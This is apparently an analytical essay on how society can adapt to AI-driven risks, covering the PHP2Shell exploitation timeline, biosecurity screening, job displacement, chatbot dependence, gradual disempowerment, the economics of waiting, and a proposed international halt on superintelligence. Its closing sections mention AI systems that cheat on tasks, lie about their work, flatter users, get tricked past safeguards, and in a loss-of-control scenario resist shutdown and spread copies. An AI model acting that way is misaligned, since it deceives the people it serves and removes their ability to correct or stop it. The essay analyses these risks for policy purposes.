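Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders, was an attempt to use an adaptation buffer. It increased L by about two months, from April to June 2026. Defenders used the time well to find flaws but were slower to fix them. In late May, most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no patch, though many had been reported only recently.

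Finding bugs faster cannot by itself remove this delay. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm that the flaw is real and write a repair that doesn't break anything else. Then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Publishing the repair can increase the danger to those who haven't installed it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed, and AI makes that comparison quicker.

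The restricted release still had value, because if a flaw was repaired in May, a buyer in June cannot exploit it on an updated machine. But if the lag of six to seven months applies to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match its April performance in October or November 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want schools, small businesses and power companies to get the same AI-assisted testing, and they want rewards for experts who find flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

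### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers prepared to repair two flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The maintainers meant to keep the details secret until the repair was ready.

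The secret got out early. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of the first known attempted attack, which was on one of the decoy servers Amazon runs to attract attackers. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, gives the times when CrowdSec began blocking attacks.

| October 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | An unknown attacker tries to exploit the flaws on an Amazon decoy |
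| 20 | Details and a sample attack leak |
| 21, 10:13 | CrowdSec releases a rule that filters out the malicious requests |
| 21, 10:37 | The rule blocks its first request |
| 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the repair |
| 22 | Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has seen millions of attempts |
| 25 | A security company finds traces of an attack that took over 25 servers |

The public had no buffer for these flaws, because at least one attacker was trying to use them four days before the repair was released. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of them or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website.

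Even so, the feared wave of break-ins did not come in the first week. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster. The public attack code did not work on an ordinary PHP server. Tsai cites the computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the attack has to reach the same slot on a server several times, and on a busy website other visitors' requests keep disturbing the order. Half of the 1,187 addresses CrowdSec saw sent only one request in five days, which looks like testing.

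Defences that protected many customers at once deserve some of the credit. CrowdSec's rule was in place nearly four hours before PHP's own repair, and it protected servers whose owners had not yet updated them. The hosting company DreamHost applied the repair across its whole network, so owners of small websites there did not have to do anything. Shared spam filters have the same advantage, because they do not rely on each reader to be wary.

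The public was also lucky, because the attack would not have stayed difficult. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on a researcher's decoys, whose setup made them easier to attack. It also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had privately built an exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked on busy servers with normal settings. If a criminal had built that exploit first and released it on 21 October, defenders would have had hours to update a large part of the internet.

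The immediate disruption came mostly from precautions, such as banks and airlines in Japan taking services offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. The small number of known break-ins cannot settle this, because updating and shutting down servers helped keep the number small. Officials also had to decide how to respond before anyone knew how difficult the attack would be.

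The attack on the 25 servers gives a better idea of where such defences fail. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), a suspected China-linked attacker began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls (devices meant to protect a network) whose control pages were open to the internet. About 5,000 revealed their software version. The attacker chose 240 in four countries and took full control of 25, three of them in a network affiliated with the American government.

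Those firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, and PHP's October repairs covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so their owners had to depend on the manufacturer for a repair. The attacker also used a Linux flaw that had been public since May to gain full control. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many other servers run outdated versions of PHP. A fast average speed of repair therefore gives only limited protection, because an attacker can search the whole internet for machines that nobody has updated.

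There were signs that AI helped with this attack too. Dream, the security company that discovered it, found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking program set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi, two Chinese families of open-weight models. Dream also thought the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. These findings do not show how much longer the attack would have taken without AI, but they do show that such tools are already available to attackers.

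### Proving that a flaw is absent

Testing can find flaws in software but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out specific kinds of flaw. A programmer states exactly what the software must never do, such as read memory outside the space set aside for it. The programmer, or now an AI model, then writes a mathematical proof that the software obeys this rule for every input the rule covers. A small separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

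The method used to be too slow for most software. The best-known example, the core of an operating system called seL4, took about 20 person-years to verify. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made pieces of software that other programs use. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before it could complete the proof.

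A proof that software has no flaws of a certain kind could change the race between attackers and defenders, because neither side would have to look for those flaws. One of the PHP flaws corrupted the server's memory, which is the kind of error such proofs can rule out. The protection also stays as strong when attackers get better AI, because there are no memory errors left to find.

But the proofs cover only the properties somebody thought to state. One of Anthropic's examples applies only to programs that do one thing at a time and to inputs up to a set size. The code could still contain other kinds of mistake, such as letting the wrong user see a file. The 123 libraries are also a tiny share of the software in use, and a hospital gets no benefit from a verified library until somebody installs it. With proofs, slow organisations will therefore need fewer emergency repairs in future, but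 they won't get much help with the old machines they already have.

### How much AI helps a novice with biology

The time available to prepare defences against biological weapons depends first on whether AI makes an attack practical for people who could not have managed it before. In early 2025 OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, a judgement Toner cites. Later that year several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would give such help.

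The evidence differs sharply between written and practical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on questions relevant to biosecurity as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts on most of the tests that experts had taken.

A laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that use the same general skills as work with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks, but none of the differences was clearly more than chance. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical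 task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that an attacker needs more than information. They also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and society can guard these without controlling AI models. However, the participants used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of December 2026. The trial could also easily have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. And it tested beginners. Someone with a biology degree might gain more, because they could already do the practical work and might lack only the advice.

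### Biological defences that can be ready beforehand

Screening DNA orders is the biological defence most like a software update, because a better screening program or list of dangerous sequences can reach many suppliers quickly. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the DNA for them. They had kept the details private and worked with the programs' makers on a fix. Afterwards the programs detected about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work, although nobody made the proteins to test whether they did.

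That adaptation was carefully planned and borrowed its procedure from software security. But an improved program only protects people if suppliers use it. Companies in the main voluntary screening group are often said to have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes to order, which would still let a determined buyer go elsewhere. Membership does not guarantee good screening either. With the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised test orders for harmless fragments of a dangerous virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments.

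Legislation has moved more slowly than the technology. In 2024 the American government announced that researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to rewrite the policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The original rule did not cover private buyers without federal money.

If screening fails, the remaining defences have to deal with an outbreak, and there the comparison with software breaks down.

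| Defence | What has to happen first | Speed once it is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | A programmer writes and tests a repair | Hours to publish, but years to reach the slowest users |
| DNA screening | Suppliers adopt good software and governments close the gaps | Weeks or months to respond to a new method of evasion |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories set up regular testing of patients, travellers or sewage | Days or weeks to notice an outbreak |
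| Protective equipment | Factories make masks and somebody stores them | Days to distribute |
| Vaccine | Researchers design and test it, and factories produce it | About 11 months for the first Covid vaccines, and longer for most of the world |

Covid vaccines were developed in record time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. Designing one of the vaccines took only days. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all the rest of the time, and better AI can shorten them only so far, because volunteers' immune systems need time to respond. At the end of 2021, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had by then led to nearly 15 million more deaths than usual.

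An international effort now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even this would be late for a fast outbreak. If infections doubled every five days and nobody did anything to slow them, one infection would become about a million in 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour, but early detection is still valuable. At that doubling rate, surveillance that caught the outbreak 20 days earlier would let the response start with a sixteenth as many infections.

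Masks and cleaner indoor air work against almost any airborne disease. A government can therefore start work on them long before anyone can predict which pathogen an attacker will choose, and need not fit the work into a lag of half a year. But it is hard to pay for something that may sit unused for decades. The United States distributed much of its stock of high-quality masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not fully replace them. When Covid arrived, the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

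## Slow changes that weaken the means of adapting

Officials can count the masks in a warehouse to see when a stockpile is running low, but the other resources a society uses to adapt are harder to count. When British towns slowed their traffic, they relied on taxes paid out of wages, voters whom councillors had to listen to, engineers who knew how to redesign a road, and public attention to children's deaths. A harm that reduces any of these also weakens society's ability to respond to it.

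Spam did not weaken the means of fighting it. Email providers kept their engineers and their income however much spam arrived, and every message gave their filters another example to learn from. Job loss, dependence on chatbots and a gradual loss of human influence over institutions could weaken people's ability to adapt. Economists know a good deal about job loss, but concern about the loss of human influence still rests mostly on arguments about the future.

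### How displaced workers find new work

According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase the demand for labour. Even if total employment rises, some people lose their occupation. Unemployment insurance replaces part of their wages for a limited time, so they can look for a suitable job instead of taking the first one offered. Retraining teaches them skills that other employers want. Some can also move to an occupation that uses what they already know.

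These arrangements help, but displaced workers still lose a lot. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost jobs at struggling firms were still earning about a quarter less than expected several years later. Goldman Sachs similarly found, according to the education consultancy Whiteboard Advisors, that people displaced by new technologies have lower earnings and less secure jobs for a decade. The best retraining programmes prepare people for particular industries where employers are hiring. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reported in 2022 that such programmes raised earnings by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But the programmes were small and screened their applicants carefully, so a national scheme might do worse.

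The consultancy McKinsey expects the American economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, its report *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Retraining the workers who need it would mean teaching about 940,000 people a year if the change were spread evenly over ten years. If it took three years, colleges would need places for more than 3 million a year and would first have to find the teachers.

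Faster automation also makes retraining a worse investment. Suppose a course costs a worker $40,000 in fees and lost wages and leads to a job that pays $8,000 a year more. The worker breaks even after five years. If AI takes over the new job after three, the worker has lost $16,000 and has to start again.

Mass displacement can also weaken the system that finds people new work. Imagine a region with 100,000 workers, where colleges and employers find new occupations each year for 40% of those who need one. The number out of work levels off when placements equal new losses. But people without wages pay less tax and spend less at local businesses, so suppose the 40% falls steadily as more people lose work, and reaches zero when 20,000 are out of work. If x people are out of work, the number placed each year is

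0.4 × x × (1 − x ÷ 20,000)

which can never exceed 2,000.

| Workers displaced each year | Eventually out of work if 40% are always placed | Eventually out of work if the share falls |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2,000 | about 2,300 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | about 5,500 |
| 2,400 | 6,000 | keeps rising |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a moderately faster change can turn a manageable problem into one that makes itself worse. Once more than about 14,500 people were out of work, slowing displacement back to 1,600 a year would no longer be enough for the region to recover. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that a major disruption to the labour market could cause unrest that would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. A national government can rescue one region with taxes from the others, but it has less to give if AI displaces workers everywhere at once.

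### The labour market in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used US payroll records from ADP, which cover millions of workers, and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

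The 19% is the gap in young workers' employment between the more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. If both groups started at 100, they would end at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Growth in the less exposed occupations accounts for nearly half of the gap.

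Several details suggest that AI contributes to the gap. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, it remains when technology firms are left out, and the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI caused.

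*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a broader report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But a pre-pandemic trend is an unreliable guide to what would have happened without AI, and according to the report, higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

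*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the French central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Firms in a central bank survey of about 7,000 in early 2026 predicted that AI would have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais.

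The Canadian evidence is less worrying. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. They caution that some of the trends in their data began before AI was widely available, and that the causes of the more recent ones are unclear. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). But the Bank of Canada found that unemployment risk in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people were taking longer to find work in them.

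These studies disagree about how much AI has affected employment, but where they find a change, it is mostly in hiring. This makes adapting harder because much of the help for workers begins when they are dismissed. A graduate whom nobody hires has no lost wages to insure and, in most American states, cannot claim unemployment benefit without recent earnings. There is also no factory closure or union negotiation to draw public attention. The graduate may blame the rejections on bad luck or a poor application, and voters may not see a problem that needs a response.

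Fewer junior jobs also make retraining less useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment weakened among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. It grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. Courses mostly teach codified knowledge, and people usually acquire tacit knowledge in a junior job. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can hope to recruit experienced staff from its competitors later, but this won't work if the competitors stop hiring juniors too.

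Some workers are much better placed to adapt than others. In early 2026 Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre compared how exposed American occupations were to AI with how easily their workers could cope with losing a job, judging by savings, age, transferable skills and the number of other jobs nearby. Of the 37 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, about 26 million had an above-average capacity to adapt. But about 6 million workers, 86% of them women, had high exposure and little capacity to adapt. Many of them worked in clerical and administrative jobs. The measure predicts who would cope, but it has not yet been tested against a large wave of job losses.

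Irwin and Brown also describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an adviser to three American presidents. Sperling wants governments to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. A cash payment can replace a wage, but cash alone would not give people the power they have when employers compete for workers, which lets them turn down a bad job or demand better conditions.

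### Company, advice and practice

Unlike someone who loses a job, a person who relies on a chatbot for company, advice or thinking may not notice any harm and may even feel better off. Smokers may likewise notice no harm from their first cigarettes.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2025 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In another, week-long study, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. Users also underestimated how much the companion would help. These are real benefits, but a week is too short to show whether people will eventually neglect their friends.

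A longer experiment gives more cause for concern. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to have different kinds of conversation with text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the average effect of four weeks of use.

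Advice can do harm because people like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked participants to discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated flattering answers as better and were more inclined to use such a chatbot again. Customers who choose a chatbot by how satisfied they feel will therefore favor the flattering one, and developers who train on customers' ratings may make chatbots more flattering.

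Several studies have found that people who rely on AI learn less or lose practice. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. They did not realise that they had learned less. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

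Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers in an experiment published in early 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it do the work for them.

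Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without its help, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

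Losing a skill does not always matter if the tool is reliable and always available, as calculators are for long division. It matters more when people need the skill to check the tool's work, because they become worse at catching errors just as they come to rely on the tool more. The Turkish students did not notice the effect on their own skills, and a hospital cannot depend on doctors to notice it either. It has to give them regular practice without AI and test them without it from time to time. The American aviation regulator took a similar step in 2013, when it urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was worried that autopilots were eroding their skills.

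### When institutions no longer need people

This problem is most far-reaching when it weakens the institutions that would organise any response. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the observation that institutions broadly give people what they want, but not automatically. Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and can pay for it because they do useful work too. People influence such systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A company that cannot find workers has to improve its offer, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated.

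Being needed has often given people little protection. Slave owners, for example, depended completely on the labour of the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour, but argue that even brutal systems left people some influence and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic needs. History therefore supports a limited version of the claim, in which a system that depends on people must meet a minimum of their needs to survive for long, and rights and elections provide any protection beyond that.

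The next claim is that AI will reduce this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. But AI may eventually do almost any mental work better than people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the change. A company can copy an AI system in minutes and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that insist on close human supervision may lose business to those that do not. Families and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. Labour-market evidence from 2026 does not yet show changes on this scale, though weaker hiring of junior workers is what the early stage of this last mechanism would look like.

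If people are no longer needed, their deliberate influence weakens too. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the business without the strikers. Consumers direct the economy through their spending, which is about 70% of national output in the United States, and most people get the money from wages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that prosperity could hide this loss of influence. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while people's incomes only double. Everyone can buy twice as much, but if people's spending once directed the whole economy, it now directs a fifth of it. They might then be outbid for land and energy.

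The argument is harder to make about votes, because the law does not tie them to wages. Politicians court retired people, who do little paid work, but the retired live in countries whose taxpayers, officials and soldiers are working people. States that live on oil are a closer comparison. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, partly because rulers who do not need to tax their citizens face less pressure to answer to them. Norway, which already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, remained a democracy. This suggests that a country can keep its citizens' influence after it stops needing their labour, provided it has secured that influence in advance.

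Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people who noticed these changes might not be able to use the state to protect themselves. Companies that profit from AI could spend some of their gains on influencing laws and public opinion, and governments funded by taxes on those profits would have less reason to resist. The institutions that might have corrected one another would all be changing in the same direction. Making individual AI systems obey their owners would not solve this, because the owners would still face the same competition.

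The main objection is that institutions change slowly and can require people to make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's general view of slow change supports the first point, and existing law supports the second. British companies must have at least one human director, and many countries use juries. A rule that binds every company in a country also removes much of the competitive pressure, since no domestic rival can gain by breaking it. Competition between countries is harder to remove. The requirement for a human director may also become a formality if the director only signs what an AI system has prepared.

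The argument is therefore most convincing as an account of the effects incentives would have if AI could do nearly all work. It is much less informative about when that might happen, and no society has yet been through it. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. But slow change gives people time to act while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers.

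### Keeping people in charge of decisions

One example from Bernardi and colleagues is a narrower version of this danger. Institutions turn to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until it has replaced company board members, policymakers or military commanders. The initial harm occurs when AI makes important decisions on a large scale and nobody can supervise them effectively. The impact may be some decisions far worse than a person would have made, even if AI decides better on average, or in the extreme case a permanent loss of control over society. Bernardi and colleagues offer their remedies as illustrations and do not claim they would work.

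To avoid the harm, governments could limit automated decisions in certain industries and public offices until AI has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new medicines. This is practical where a regulator already issues licences and can measure results. But a trial that compares average performance can easily miss a rare disaster, and a trial of one system cannot show what happens when thousands of institutions adopt similar ones. The restriction also ends if the AI passes its trial, even though people may keep losing skills and influence.

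As a defence, the law could require a person to approve certain decisions. An American bill of 2023 would have required this for launching nuclear weapons. Such a rule suits rare, important decisions better than routine ones. An official who has to approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. Bernardi and colleagues also propose audits and protection for whistleblowers, but they note that AI's work may become so hard for people to follow that institutions rely on AI auditors too.

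A manager can check whether human reviewers are really catching errors by mixing in decisions known to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real luggage. The test costs little and would reveal a loss of skill before a real error did.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers that are already in place, as competition authorities break up companies that harm consumers. Shared incident reports would help the agencies recognise failures scattered across many institutions. But competition cases are slow. The American government sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. An agency that removes an AI system also needs people to take over the system's work immediately. If a hospital or ministry no longer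 employs anyone who can do that work, the agency may have to leave the system running. Institutions would therefore have to keep trained people in reserve and let them practise, even in years when the AI seems to do well without them.

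## Harms that allow no second attempt

A hospital that keeps trained staff in reserve can survive a failed AI system and then choose a better one. Most adaptation works this way. People notice that something has gone wrong and change what they do. But they can do this only if the error leaves them with enough people, money and authority to make the change.

Wildavsky generally preferred learning from error to preventing it, but he made an exception for dangers from which a society could not recover. *The Prophylactic Presidency*, which he wrote with Weiner, explains why this exception is hard to apply. Only a limited number of evils have already appeared, but people can imagine any number of others. A society may therefore overlook the one disaster that destroys it, or exhaust itself preparing for disasters that would never have happened.

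In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to handle floods, epidemics and reactor accidents because these left survivors who could adjust. Nobody can learn that way from extinction, so Bostrom argued that people have to foresee such a danger and act before it happens. He also warned that institutions formed by survivable disasters may be poorly suited to doing this. The historical record is little help in judging how likely such a disaster is, because anyone who can consult it lives in a civilisation that has survived so far.

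People can still learn from many irreversible harms. Nobody can bring back the people a pandemic kills, but the survivors can build better defences before the next one. For harms like these, whether to act now or wait depends on how long the damage lasts and how people find out about it.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a new technology will probably yield benefits of 10 a year, but there is a 10% chance that it will instead cause harms of 50 a year. Either using it for a year or studying it for a year without using it will reveal which. A government deciding whether to allow its release looks ten years ahead and counts every year equally.

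If the harm stops when people stop using the technology, the first year of use is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. There is then a 90% chance of nine more good years, worth 90, and a 10% chance that the government withdraws the technology. Releasing the technology now is worth 4 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. Studying it first gives up the first year's 4 and is worth 81.

If the harm continues after people stop using the technology, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Waiting is still worth 81, because the government never releases the harmful version.

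| Situation | Release now | Study for a year, then decide | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stops when use stops | 85 | 81 | 0 |
| Harm continues after use stops | 40 | 81 | 0 |
| Harm continues after use stops, and study reveals nothing | 40 | 36 | 0 |

In the last row, a year of study only delays the same gamble and loses a year's expected benefit. The choice is therefore between releasing the technology, which is worth 40, and never releasing it, which is worth 0. The government should release it, even though the harm would be permanent. Irreversibility is a strong reason to wait only if people will learn something by waiting.

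The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974 about decisions on natural land. A government can put off damming a valley and still build the dam later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher showed that if more information is coming, even a decision-maker who does not mind risk should be more reluctant to take a step that cannot be undone. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives "quasi-option value". In the example it is 45, the value of waiting with the lesson (81) minus the value of waiting without it (36).

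With these numbers, a cautious government also needs much less certainty of harm to justify waiting when the harm is permanent. If a year of study will settle the question, waiting is better than releasing when the chance of harm is above about 2% for permanent harm, or about 17% for reversible harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry in their model can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning. An industry should switch only when

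extra output a year > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would appear if it were coming, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and L is the lasting loss if it could not. If every industry can switch back, η is zero and an industry should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. That is the first row of the table.

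In their model, μ falls the longer no disaster occurs. If μ starts at 10% and λ is 0.2, five years without a disaster reduce it to about 4%. The best course is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. A technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption, because its potential damage grows along with its capabilities and a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits that will still be available later. Private companies tend to move too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each industry's use of the technology according to the harm it could do or, if that is impossible, perhaps ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

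Their result depends on people learning about harms over time, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI, they learn nothing by waiting. When adoption is also reversible, it can make sense to release a technology that is expected to do more harm than good in its first year. If the chance of harm in the example rises to 50%, the first year is worth −20 on average, but releasing the technology is still worth 25 over ten years because the government keeps it only if it turns out well.

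When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that starting with partial adoption can be best. Suppose the government in the example allows a trial covering a tenth of all use, and any harm continues only among the users in the trial. If the trial is certain to reveal any harm, it is worth about 77, nearly as much as a year of successful study. But Gans assumes that smaller trials are less likely to reveal harms. If the trial has only a tenth of the chance of revealing the harm, and the government then allows full use unless it has seen a problem, the trial is worth about 40, hardly more than immediate release.

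A trial also limits harm only if the harm stays in proportion to the number of users. A pathogen can spread as widely from a small laboratory as from a large one, and so can a computer program that copies itself. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his argument is much more persuasive about those.

### The case for halting the development of superintelligence

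In a sudden loss of control, an AI system would pursue aims that nobody intended and prevent people from stopping it. Switching off the original system might achieve nothing because copies were already running elsewhere, and the harm would then continue after people stopped using the system. The important question is whether people could learn enough beforehand without building the dangerous system. The gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues could happen without a sudden loss of control, and people might have years to respond.

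In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not expect developers to learn enough in time. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They believe humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, wars and economic upheaval, terrible as these would be, but they single out AI that permanently disempowers people because it would plausibly lead to extinction.

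Scher and colleagues begin their argument with how developers make AI. An automated training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in a model, and nobody can reliably read an aim from those numbers or insert one. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems. Users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie about what they have done. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so developers could not fix the problem in the next version the way they do with ordinary software.

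They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while researchers work out how to make it safe. The coalition would ban any training run that used more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) basic calculations. Runs using between a hundredth of that and the full amount would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unregulated. The limit would be strict, since developers had already used four or five times as much computation to train the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models.

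The coalition would enforce the agreement mainly by controlling AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because better methods can produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation, the coalition would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify.

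A national halt would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it could gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They estimate that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

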